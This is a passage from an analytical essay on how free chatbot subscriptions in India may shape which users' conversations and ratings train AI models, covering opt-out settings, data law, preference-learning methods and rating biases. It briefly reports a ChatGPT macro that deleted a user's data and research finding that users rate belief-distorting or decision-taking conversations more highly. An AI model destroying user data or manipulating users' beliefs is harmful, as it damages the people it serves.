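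The difference between men and women is less certain because OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names, and its figure for India counts users while its worldwide figure counts messages. Still, ChatGPT's users in India clearly leaned male when its users as a whole did not, and the gap had been narrowing for a year before the offer.

The share of Indians' ChatGPT messages that were unrelated to work was also growing before Go became free, and it passed half in early 2025. Of these messages, a little over 35% were requests for practical guidance, about 20% for information, and nearly 20% for help with writing.

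Those who already paid used ChatGPT for more specialised work. Indian subscribers to Plus and Pro, its more expensive plans, used its data-analysis tool at about four times the global median and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at about three times. Coding was most intense in Telangana and Karnataka, the states that contain Hyderabad and Bengaluru. Anthropic found that 45.2% of the tasks Indians brought to its rival chatbot, Claude, belonged to software-related occupations, the highest share of any country. ChatGPT use was still concentrated in a handful of cities in April 2026, according to IANS's *India ranks among world's most advanced AI markets* (2026), and advanced use was even more uneven.

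Most of the Signals figures count messages, so one student in Bengaluru who sends 100 messages a day counts as much as 100 people who send one each. The sample also excludes people who opted out of having their conversations used for training, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. The figures are therefore a poor census of Indian users, but they suit the question of whose preferences could shape the model, because a conversation must take place, and its author must not have opted out, before OpenAI can learn from it.

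Later data only partly show how these users changed during the free year. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people over 35 had increased their share of messages in almost every country over the previous twelve months. *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported in September that India nevertheless had more students on ChatGPT than any other country. India is so large and young that it could well have had the most students without a free plan.

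### How people recruited by a free plan may differ

Some people who claimed a free plan would have used the ordinary free version anyway, so they change the mix of users only by sending more messages. Others started using a chatbot because of the offer, and they could differ from earlier users in ways that depend on what the company gave away.

When OpenAI made Go free, it mainly gave users higher limits, which matter most to people who keep reaching the old ones, such as the PhD student in Hyderabad who told Reuters about hitting his message caps. The free year may therefore have increased use among committed users more than it brought in beginners. Those committed users were probably young, urban and comfortable in English, like the existing users. Airtel, by contrast, offered Perplexity to customers who had never looked for an AI tool. Many may have tried it once or twice out of curiosity.

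Sensor Tower's figures fit this account but don't prove it. In November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app every day, compared with 20% of Perplexity's and 14% of Gemini's. These percentages cover everyone who used each app, whether or not they had claimed a free offer. People also open a search engine like Perplexity for different reasons than a general chatbot.

The payment and phone-plan conditions kept some Indians out, so people on low incomes, older people and those with basic phones are likely to be under-represented among those who joined through the free plans. It is much less clear how these new users compare with earlier ones, because a free plan could bring in people from smaller towns who had never considered paying, or yet more engineering students.

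The languages people use with ChatGPT suggest that it had not spread far beyond its original users in India. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 more than half of active users worldwide mainly used a language other than English, and the leading ones were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Hindi was not among them, even though India had over 100 million weekly users. Part of the reason is that Indians who don't write in English are spread across many languages. OpenAI also counts each person under the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes in both Hindi and English may count as an English user. Even so, a large share of Indian users probably wrote to ChatGPT mostly in English.

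Singh seemed to agree that the others had yet to arrive. He said further growth would depend on Hindi and regional languages, voice features, and products designed for cheap Android phones, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026). This is some evidence against the view that the free plans were a way to buy data in India's languages, because many of the people who could supply that data were not yet users a year after OpenAI began giving Go away.

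New users may also use the chatbot more over time. OpenAI followed a worldwide sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, which covers roughly the first half of the free year. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first. The figure excludes people who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. If new users in India behaved like the rest, their share of conversations would have kept rising for months after they claimed the offer.

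### After the free year

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how many people stay when the free period ends. On 3 November 2026, one day before the first free years of Go ran out, The Economic Times published Singh's claim that India ranked first. Singh called it a challenge to turn active users into paying subscribers, but did not say how many Indians paid. Perplexity's first free years ended in July 2026, and there seems to be no public count of how many Airtel customers kept the service.

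The number of paying subscribers would measure only the offer's commercial success, since people who let Go lapse can keep using the Free plan. It would be more useful to know what share of the people who first joined in November 2025 still send messages in early 2027, and to compare it with the same share for people who had used ChatGPT for years before claiming Go. If the newcomers leave much faster, the mix of users will move back towards what it was before the offer. Their old conversations could still affect later models if OpenAI was allowed to keep and train on them.

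## Which conversations and ratings may be used for training

The plans that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave away in India are personal accounts, and all three companies train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Conversations from anyone who claimed a free plan and didn't change this setting are therefore eligible for the feedback pool, but each company decides which ones to select.

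### The settings at the three companies

OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to the November 2026 version of its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can opt out by switching off "Improve the model for everyone", and they keep their chat history if they do. Opting out applies only to new conversations, so a student who does so in the tenth month of a free year leaves conversations from the first nine months available for training. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, which disappear from the user's history. It may train on some sensitive cybersecurity work done through its Trusted Access programmes even when the setting is off.

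The list of plans leaves out Go, the plan OpenAI gave away in India, and so does OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. The omission looks like outdated wording rather than a separate rule, since OpenAI tells Go subscribers that it may use their conversations and directs them to the same data controls as everyone else. The web address that once had the terms of the Indian promotion now shows OpenAI's general description of Go, with the same privacy section. People on a free year of Go therefore seem to have the same terms as people on the Free plan.

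While Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google trains its models on users' chats with the help of human reviewers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 29 June 2026 and the answers published with it on 10 August. People who don't want this have to turn the setting off, and they lose more by doing so than they would on ChatGPT. New chats stop appearing in their saved activity, and Gemini is disconnected from services such as Google Workspace. Some people who would rather not share their chats will probably leave the setting on for these reasons. Even when it is off, Google may use anonymised data made from chats to improve its services.

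Perplexity's equivalent is "AI data retention", which in September 2026 was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users. Opting out affects only later data, and Perplexity says it cannot remove training data it has already collected. The setting affects ratings as well as searches, since Perplexity says it uses both search queries and feedback reports.

### A rating can override an opt-out

If a user who has opted out of training gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including everything the user wrote before the rated answer. OpenAI explains this in the help-centre version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but not in the version on its main website, dated 13 March 2026. A user who read only the second version would reasonably think that opting out covered rated conversations too.

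Google can collect more under its rule. When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats, including any files and connected-app data in them. If a woman in Pune asks Gemini about a blood test in the morning and presses thumbs down on a recipe in the evening, Google may use both chats to develop its models, and trained reviewers may read them. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

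Because of these rules, opt-outs reduce implicit feedback more than explicit feedback. If a tenth of users in a country opted out, OpenAI could not train on their unrated conversations but could still train on every conversation they rated. A country's share of the ratings therefore depends much less on its opt-out rate than on which users rate responses.

### Accounts that stay out of the pool

By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare accounts. The same default covers anything that passes through its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. API customers can choose to share data, for instance by giving feedback in OpenAI's testing tool. Perplexity never trains on Enterprise data, and Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

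These exclusions increase the share of conversations available for training that come from people using personal accounts. An office worker in Ohio whose employer pays for ChatGPT Enterprise will probably use that account to write messages to a manager, and OpenAI does not train on those conversations by default. A student in Nagpur with a free year of ChatGPT Go writes everything in an account whose conversations OpenAI can use for training.

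Excluding some accounts from training might modestly raise India's share of eligible users. By the estimate in the previous section, India has 200 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 17%. Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented percentages, that 5% of users in India and 25% of those elsewhere chat only through excluded accounts. That would leave 190 million eligible users in India and 750 million elsewhere, raising India's share to 20%.

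Subsidies for education can have the opposite effect. If a government bought ChatGPT Edu for a million students, OpenAI would gain up to a million users but, by default, no conversations to train on. If some of those students had been using the Free plan, the country's share of the training data would shrink as they moved their coursework to the new accounts. Giving students a free year of Go could bring in the same number of users, but it would add all their conversations to the training data except those they withheld.

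Perplexity answers some questions with models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It probably reaches OpenAI's models through the API, in which case the API exclusion means that Airtel customers' questions do not train those models by default. The Airtel deal has the clearest effect of these offers on who uses a chatbot, but it may influence only the models that Perplexity trains itself.

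### Consent in Europe and India

Data-protection law can also change a country's share of the training data. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google relies mainly on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for developing its models with people's chats. This basis does not require a company to ask for consent first, so the use of chats for training can stay on by default, but users can object.

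India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 has no such general basis. A company may process personal data only with consent or for one of the listed "legitimate uses", most of which concern government functions, emergencies and employment. Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous with a clear affirmative action", and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. People must be able to read the request in English or any of the languages listed in India's constitution. The Act also covers companies that process data abroad while offering services in India, so OpenAI could not avoid it by training in the United States.

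A setting that is already on when someone opens an account is hard to describe as a clear affirmative action by the user. A company could instead rely on one of the Act's legitimate uses, which covers data that a person volunteers for a purpose stated in the company's notice, as long as the person has not objected. OpenAI could name model training in that notice and argue that people who type into ChatGPT are volunteering their words for it. In the Act's own examples, which are much narrower, a pharmacy sends a receipt to a customer who asked for one, and an estate agent looks for a flat for a client. A company could also argue that chats stripped of identifying details are no longer personal data, since the Act covers only information about an identifiable person.

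No regulator can settle these arguments yet, because the consent duties start 18 months after 13 November 2025, on 13 May 2027 (Sharma, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*). A smaller part took effect on 13 November 2026, when firms became able to apply to register as consent managers, which will let people give and withdraw consent to many companies in one place (Verma, 2026, *DPDP Dilemma*).

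The earliest free subscriptions from all three companies will have expired by May 2027, so the companies will have collected the conversations from those subscriptions before the new duties apply. If users validly consented under the older terms, a company will have to send them a notice as soon as practicable, but may keep using the data until they withdraw consent.

The law could matter more for later conversations than the subsidy did. If people in India had to opt in and one in five did, the 190 million eligible users in the example above would fall to 38 million, and India's share of the pool would drop from 20% to about 5%.

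### How a conversation becomes a reward signal

A company that is allowed to use a conversation still has to extract a preference from it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe a method for doing this. They had GPT-4o classify the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
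|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback on the answer | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users corrected or refined an answer about 21 times as often as they praised one. After the fifth exchange in a conversation, 83% of their messages were corrections or refinements. A company that could read these messages would have far more feedback than one that counted only praise, and most of that feedback would describe what was wrong with an answer.

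For example, suppose the chatbot writes the blunt draft of the message to the manager and the user replies, "make it more polite".

1. A model recognises the reply as feedback on the draft.
2. The chatbot rewrites the draft to satisfy the user. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to compare two drafts side by side.
3. A reward model scores both. Jin and colleagues discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original, or if its overall quality is poor.
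4. Another model reads the user's earlier conversations and summarises their tastes in a short description, which the researchers call a persona.
5. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, given the request and the persona.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, one of the methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot to maximise

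log σ(β × [gain(rewrite) − gain(original)])

where the gain of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The function σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β again limits how far the model moves from where it started.

Many requests have no useful follow-up. For these, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 responses and used a reward model to score each one against the user's persona. The highest-scoring response became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. A person who never comments on an answer can therefore still affect training, but the preference is a model's guess based on that person's past chats.

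The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's originals by simulating each user's reaction. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. After training on the rewrites, it won 52.0% of the time, or 54.9% when it also received the user's persona before answering. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons.

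Most of the improvement appeared without the persona, so the model had learned more than how to follow descriptions of individual users. One group's habits could therefore affect the answers other people get. But the training also made the model better at following instructions in general. The experiment did not separate this effect from changes in taste, and it did not compare users by country.

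Data from 1,268 people who had contributed a few interactions each worked better than an equal amount from 10 heavy users. If this holds at a much larger scale, conversations from someone who starts using ChatGPT because of a free plan are more useful for training than extra conversations from someone who already used it. The researchers also found that training on the rewrites added 23.4 percentage points on the user-based test with the quality filter, but only 2.5 without it. Some users give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier requests, so a company that trains on conversations has a strong reason to discard many of those it collects.

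*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more indirect way that OpenAI uses the same material. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for people who became more upset or frustrated, then look for something ChatGPT did to cause this. In one case, a user who had asked for an Excel macro discovered that it had deleted all their data. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. OpenAI uses users' mood only to find conversations worth examining, and according to Sheahan, it is "not treated as a goal or optimization target".

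This fits the view that the company decides how its model behaves, but the account covers only one research method, and the company may train more directly on conversations in other work.

### Corrections of fact and matters of taste

Companies that want one model for everyone have a reason to ignore feedback that suits only the person who gave it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) built a filter to remove such feedback. One model picked out complaints and corrections from publicly shared conversations in English. Gemini 3 Flash then decided whether each should apply to all future users who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the filter drops the correction, because others who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. The researchers consider such feedback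 useful for personalising answers but unsuitable for general training.

The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator checked 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and did not know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

Some invented examples show how the filter would treat feedback from India. If the chatbot gives the date of Diwali in 2026 as 20 October, and a user replies that it is 8 November, the correction holds for everyone and the filter should keep it. If a user asks for a dinner menu and then says "no beef", the filter will probably treat this as one person's diet. "Write it in Hinglish" would look like a personal choice of language, and "he's senior to me, make it more respectful" would look like a comment about one manager.

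Each of those decisions is sensible by itself, but many cultural preferences are shared by a large group of people and not by everyone. Because the filter judges each correction separately, it would not detect that millions of people in India had asked for the same change. If it discarded every request for a more respectful message, doubling the number of Indian users would double the number of discarded requests and leave the model's tone unchanged. Corrections of fact would still pass the filter, so those users could make the model more accurate about India without changing how politely it writes to users in Ohio.

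The filter could also make the opposite mistake. Gemini might classify respect as appropriate in any message to a manager and keep the correction, and training could then make drafts more deferential for everybody. The outcome would depend on which preferences the filtering model treats as universal, which its own training has already shaped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only English conversations and did not aim to compare countries, so their results can't show which mistake is more common.

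Useful corrections can also disappear at a later stage. The researchers planted errors in good answers and had models repair them with and without a user's feedback. Feedback helped, especially when it was specific. A small model fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong (similar to a thumbs down), and 80.8% when told how to fix it (similar to a written correction).

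The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare failed answers with the versions that Gemini 3 Flash had corrected only with the help of feedback. It preferred the corrected version only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but this estimate is much rougher because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real problem had been fixed. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections it could not recognise.

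These experiments didn't train any models, but they suggest a problem for training. A user in Pune helps a company most by correcting something the model doesn't know about Marathi usage or local bureaucracy. If the company uses a similar model to choose which corrections to learn from, the company may miss those corrections.

Both methods make it harder for users' preferences in one country to affect how a chatbot responds to users in another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discard most personal preferences, while Jin and colleagues attach them to a description of the user. An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices does neither.

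### What the companies do not disclose

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have not published the numbers that would show how much influence a country's users have. For any one country, the amount of feedback that reaches training is roughly

eligible conversations × share selected × weight given to each

and the companies disclose none of the three by country. The selection rate alone could cancel the effect of a giveaway. If India produced five times as many eligible conversations as Canada, and a company selected one in 1,000 from India and one in 200 from Canada, both countries would contribute the same number. The companies also don't reveal how much of the total reward in post-training comes from users, as opposed to hired raters, written rules and automatic tests.

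A conversation used to train Google's models may not convey the user's preference. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A user in Delhi may write the request while a reviewer decides what a good answer looks like. Google's description of this process does not disclose where the reviewers live or how often their suggestions replace users' reactions.

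New transparency laws require much less detail than this. California's AB 2013 makes developers post high-level summaries of their training data, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users "provide or generate" among its sources, alongside public data, licensed data and material from human trainers. It does not indicate how much of the data comes from users.

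The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary that discloses whether they trained a model on people's interactions with their services, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that one purpose of the summary is to help people exercise their rights over their data. The answers can be very general, as when OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the private data it obtained from partners as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined 80 of these summaries and found many of them vague or incomplete, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The EU has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, but a developer could comply by confirming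 that it trains on conversations without revealing how many come from India.

The companies could publish more without collecting new data. Google, for example, keeps data such as language and location with the chats its reviewers have read, so it could count those chats by country.

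## Who gives feedback and how rating habits differ

A country with a fifth of a chatbot's users can supply far more or far less than a fifth of its ratings. Besides how many of its users are eligible, its share depends on how often they rate answers and how heavily the company counts each rating:

country's share of the pool = (users × share eligible × rate of rating × sampling weight) ÷ (the same product, summed over all countries)

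The rate of rating is the average number of ratings an eligible user gives in a period such as a month. The sampling weight combines the share of those ratings that the company selects with how much it counts each one.

Suppose 20 of every 100 users live in one country, and everyone is eligible. Those 20 give one rating a month each, while the other 80 give two. The country's users supply 20 of the 180 ratings, or 11%, although they make up 20% of all users. If the company doubles the weight of their ratings, those ratings count as 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the country's users had instead rated twice as often as everyone else, they would have supplied a third of the ratings without any reweighting.

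By the rough estimate in the previous section, India had about 20% of ChatGPT's eligible users, so its share of the ratings could plausibly be anywhere in this range. OpenAI has not published how often people in each country rate answers.

### Few answers get a rating

Most people rarely press the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a coding assistant, Cider Chat, whose users rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, and so from at most about 120 users. Users averaged 17 conversations each, which implies roughly 350 users, so at least two-thirds of them never rated anything. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a tool that reviews research papers gave a thumbs up to 1.5% of its comments and a thumbs down to 1.0%.

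When users rate so few answers, a small difference in rating habits has a large effect. If users in India rated 1% of answers and users in Canada rated 2%, a user in Canada would have twice as much influence on training as a user in India who used the chatbot equally often.

People also express different things with buttons than with words. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 59% of the thumbs ratings were positive. Jin and colleagues found that corrections far outnumber praise in written messages, and they suggest this is because satisfied users often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found very little praise in publicly shared conversations, and frequent negative feedback in later messages.

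A company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may receive more approval than complaint, while one that trains on users' messages receives mostly corrections. A country's share of the feedback could differ a lot between the two. If people in Pune seldom press thumbs down but readily type "make it more polite", they will have little influence on the ratings and much more on the corrections.

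Approval doesn't always mean the answer was good, either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or make their decisions for them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Some users may have been thanking the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

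### Who rates, and why

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that there is little research on how users experience chatbot feedback tools. The main exception they cite is the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users by Cooper and Zafiroglu, which found that frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to have given a thumbs up or down, though the association was weak. Age, gender and region had no detectable association with using thumbs, but region was moderately associated with writing comments.

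The result for region is almost no help with India because only 9 of the 507 people who gave their region lived in Asia, and the researchers merged small regions before running their tests. They also looked mainly for people who had already given feedback, so we can't use the survey to estimate what share of all users rate answers. More than half of those who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the logs from Cider Chat, though the two groups used different products and people may overestimate how often they rated answers.

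Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would achieve nothing. Companies could probably get more ratings by making the feedback buttons easier to notice, and the effect would be largest in countries with many new users.

Frequent users have more answers to rate and also tend to rate a larger share of them. Suppose a student in Bengaluru has 100 conversations a month and rates 2% of the answers, while a shopkeeper in Patna has 10 and rates 1%. If their conversations are equally long, the student gives 20 times as many ratings from 10 times as many conversations. OpenAI's free year of Go mainly raised limits for people who kept reaching them, so it may have increased ratings proportionally more than it increased the number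 of users. Airtel customers who tried Perplexity once out of curiosity probably added few ratings.

The interface also affects feedback. Frik and colleagues examined 40 popular products with generative AI features, and 32 of them asked for feedback. These almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often, or in less detail. Phone and web versions often differed. Some phone versions asked only for complaints, and some offered no way to give feedback even though the web version did. On phones, users sometimes had to press and hold an answer to see a feedback option.

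This could reduce the number of ratings from India if users there rely more on phones than users elsewhere do. This is an inference, because Frik and colleagues studied how the forms were designed, not how many people filled them in. They tested their own prototype on 13 eBay users in the United States, aged 36 to 70, who have little in common with the students using ChatGPT in India.

### What public collections can show

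Companies keep their feedback private, so most evidence about rater pools comes from public datasets. One of the largest outside English comes from compar:IA, a website run by the French government. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and then the site reveals which models wrote them. The site collected more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). About 89% of the material is in French.

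That is roughly four votes for every ten requests, far above the rates for Cider Chat or the paper-review tool. People visit compar:IA to compare models, and they have to give feedback to find out which models they were comparing. A company that wanted more ratings from one country could probably get them by changing how it asks for feedback.

compar:IA requires no account and records no age, occupation, education or location. This protects privacy and makes voting easy, but it rules out reweighting. To reweight a pool, a company or researcher gives each group the weight

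weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the pool

If people under 25 cast half the votes but made up 15% of the population, weighting the votes to match the population would count each of theirs as 0.3. Nobody can calculate such weights for compar:IA, because nobody knows who cast the votes. Language is a poor substitute for that information, since a vote in French could come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar.

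The missing information matters because the voters are not a cross-section of France. Termignon and colleagues describe them as skewed towards people already interested in AI. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for about a third of the requests. In 2026 the organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through Pix, a national programme that teaches and certifies digital skills. Adding compar:IA to a curriculum can change who votes, much as a free subscription can change who uses ChatGPT. The organisers may later ask volunteers for broad details about themselves.

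OpenAI and Google know much more about their users and could reweight by country. But reweighting works badly when a group is tiny, because one person with unusual tastes could change the result. Asia has about 59% of the world's people, so each of the nine Asian respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey would have to count about 33 times to match the continent's share.

#### Do different raters reward different things?

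Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits raters reward in several collections. For each pair of answers, an AI model judged which one showed more of a trait, such as politeness or length. The researchers then checked how often human raters had chosen that answer. Their measure, called strength, works out as

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs that differ on the trait

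where agreement is how often raters chose the answer with more of the trait. If 80% of pairs differed in length and raters chose the longer answer in 60% of those, the strength would be 0.16. Zero means that the trait had no consistent relation to people's choices, and a negative number means that they tended to choose the answer with less of it.

The MultiPref dataset has five judgements for each of 10,000 pairs of responses: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from the model GPT-4 Turbo. Many people did the human judging, each covering only some of the pairs.

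| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three groups rewarded the same traits, but to different degrees. If every pair of answers had differed in length, the experts would have picked the longer one about 65% of the time and the non-experts about 68%. Replacing experts with ordinary users would make a reward model favour long answers a little more, but would not reverse what it had learned.

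Raters in PRISM, a dataset that researchers deliberately gathered from several countries, favoured more polite and less casual answers than people who voted on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. This doesn't show that the two groups have different tastes, because the subjects also differed. PRISM concentrates on controversial and value-laden subjects, while Chatbot Arena's visitors ask about whatever they like, and people may prefer a politer answer about abortion than about a spreadsheet. To test whether tastes differ, researchers would have to give both groups the same pairs of answers.

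#### American spelling in the training data

Public post-training data also leans heavily towards American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 21 datasets for 1,813 pairs of matching American and British spellings and words. Of the 28.9 million occurrences they found, 76% were American, rising to 81% in the preference, reward-model and safety datasets. American forms were more common in all 21 datasets.

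The audit's 76% is the share of spelling variants that were American, so it doesn't show how much of the rating Americans did. Someone in Delhi who compares two answers that both contain "color" adds two American spellings to the dataset whichever one they choose. Models write many of the answers that people rate, and the books and web pages they learn from before post-training also mostly use American spelling. In Wikipedia, for example, 73% of the spelling variants were American.

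The audit still shows a limit on what a model can learn from Indian users' choices between answers. British conventions are well established in India's schools, government and courts, as Nayeem and Rafiei note, so many users there would presumably write "colour". But if both answers use the American spelling, users can't choose the British one. They could ask for it in written corrections or instructions. Asking models for British English made them use more of it, though American forms sometimes remained dominant.

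### Habits of agreeing and going to extremes

People with the same opinion of a chatbot's answer may also rate it differently. Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence, and others favour the ends of a scale, a habit called extreme responding. Both habits vary between countries, so a difference between two national averages may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires rather than what they think.

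Extreme responding should affect thumbs ratings less than ratings on a five-point scale. People who would give an answer four or five stars would all press thumbs up. The habit could still affect who votes, if people with moderate opinions don't bother. Most participants in Frik and colleagues' tests preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one complained that five stars offered "too many shades of gray".

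Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, applies only loosely to chatbot ratings, because pressing thumbs up is not the same as agreeing with a statement. The closest equivalent is leniency, or how readily someone approves of an answer of a given quality. If leniency differs between countries, it could skew a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users in India approve of 90% of answers and users in the United States approve of 70%, and that neither group cares whether a message to a manager is apologetic or blunt. The chatbot writes most of its apologetic drafts for people in India, so Indian users supply 80% of the ratings of apologetic drafts and 20% of the ratings of blunt ones. The approval rates are

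apologetic: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%

blunt: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74%

The apologetic draft leads by 12 points even though nobody prefers it. A reward model that did not account for where the ratings came from could learn to favour apologies everywhere.

The company could correct for differences in rating habits by subtracting each country's average approval rate. But if the chatbot is worse at Marathi than at English, users in Pune may approve of fewer answers because they receive worse ones. Subtracting the average would then hide the chatbot's weakness in Marathi. To know whether the correction is right, the company has to find out whether people are rating harshly or getting worse answers.

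### What Groupon customers did on Yelp

A study of American discount customers distinguished between these two explanations. In 2011 the website Groupon sold vouchers for restaurants, salons and other local businesses, usually at about half price. Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas (2012), in *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings*, matched 5,472 of these businesses to their pages on the review site Yelp and collected more than seven million reviews. Reviews of these businesses that mentioned Groupon averaged 3.27 stars, compared with 3.73 for those that didn't. Ratings fell on the day an offer began and again just before the vouchers expired.

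Bargain hunters' low scores seemed to come from the particular visits they made with a Groupon voucher, rather than from being hard to please in general. The researchers found that the same people were no harsher than other reviewers when rating businesses that had not offered a Groupon deal, and gave fewer one-star and five-star ratings.

Byers and colleagues found evidence for three causes:

- Customers used vouchers to try unfamiliar things. When reviewers mentioned Groupon, 33% of the businesses were of a type they had reviewed nowhere else, compared with 16% when the same people did not mention it.
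- A minority of businesses seem to have served voucher customers badly. The florist FTD, for instance, showed Groupon customers higher prices than everyone else.
- Some of the other reviews were probably too generous, because businesses had solicited or faked them.

The first cause is the most relevant to free chatbot plans. A free year encourages people to try a product they would not have paid for, and some will find it doesn't suit them. An Airtel customer who expects Perplexity to chat like a friend may be disappointed by a search engine with citations. The resulting thumbs down would accurately reflect a poor match, and a company would be wrong to give it less weight because it thinks free subscribers are fussy.

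The other two causes apply less well to chatbots. OpenAI has no obvious reason to give free subscribers worse answers than paying ones, and nobody's business depends on how users rate a chatbot's answer. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also private and takes less effort than writing a public Yelp review. The study covered 20 American metropolitan areas, so it can't show how customers in India would behave.

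Discounts may also attract people who rate a lot. In the same data, reviewers who had mentioned Groupon had written about 90 reviews each, twice as many as the others. But part of this gap exists only because people who write more reviews have more chances to mention Groupon.

### Why comparing two answers helps

A company can avoid much of the problem of leniency by asking people to choose between two answers. Let q(A) and q(B) be how good a rater thinks two drafts are, and let b be the rater's leniency. With thumbs, the rater approves of draft A if q(A) + b is high enough, so a generous rater approves of more drafts. In a comparison, the rater chooses according to

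[q(A) + b] − [q(B) + b] = q(A) − q(B)

and b disappears. In the invented example above, users in both countries would split evenly between the apologetic and blunt drafts, and the false 12-point lead would vanish. Comparisons can also be easier to make. Findeis and colleagues point out that it is often simpler to say which of two answers is friendlier than to give each a consistent friendliness score.

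These rating habits can still affect answers on some forms. If people can answer "both good" or "both bad", lenient raters will probably choose "both good" more often. If the form asks whether an answer is slightly or much better, people who favour extremes will probably choose "much better".

Comparisons also lose information, because a rater who dislikes both drafts still has to pick one. A thumbs down on each would have shown that the rater disliked both.

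Comparisons also don't change who takes part or how carefully they read. Termignon and colleagues warn that some voters may not read both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting. If raters in one country hurry more than raters elsewhere, their choices could look like a national taste for long answers. A company can check for some of this carelessness by showing the same pair again in the opposite order. A rater in Pune who picks the apologetic draft both times probably wants the apology. If the rater picks the draft on the left both times, the company learns very little about how to write to a manager.

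## How preferences vary between and within countries

New raters in India can change a model only if they choose different answers from the people whose feedback the company already has. In the largest direct cross-country comparison so far, people within each country disagreed widely about everyday requests, but the overall pattern of choices looked much the same in India and the United States. The same research also found a limit to what can be learned from ratings, because people can choose only among the answers a model offers, and those answers tend to share the same values.

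### The same requests in five countries

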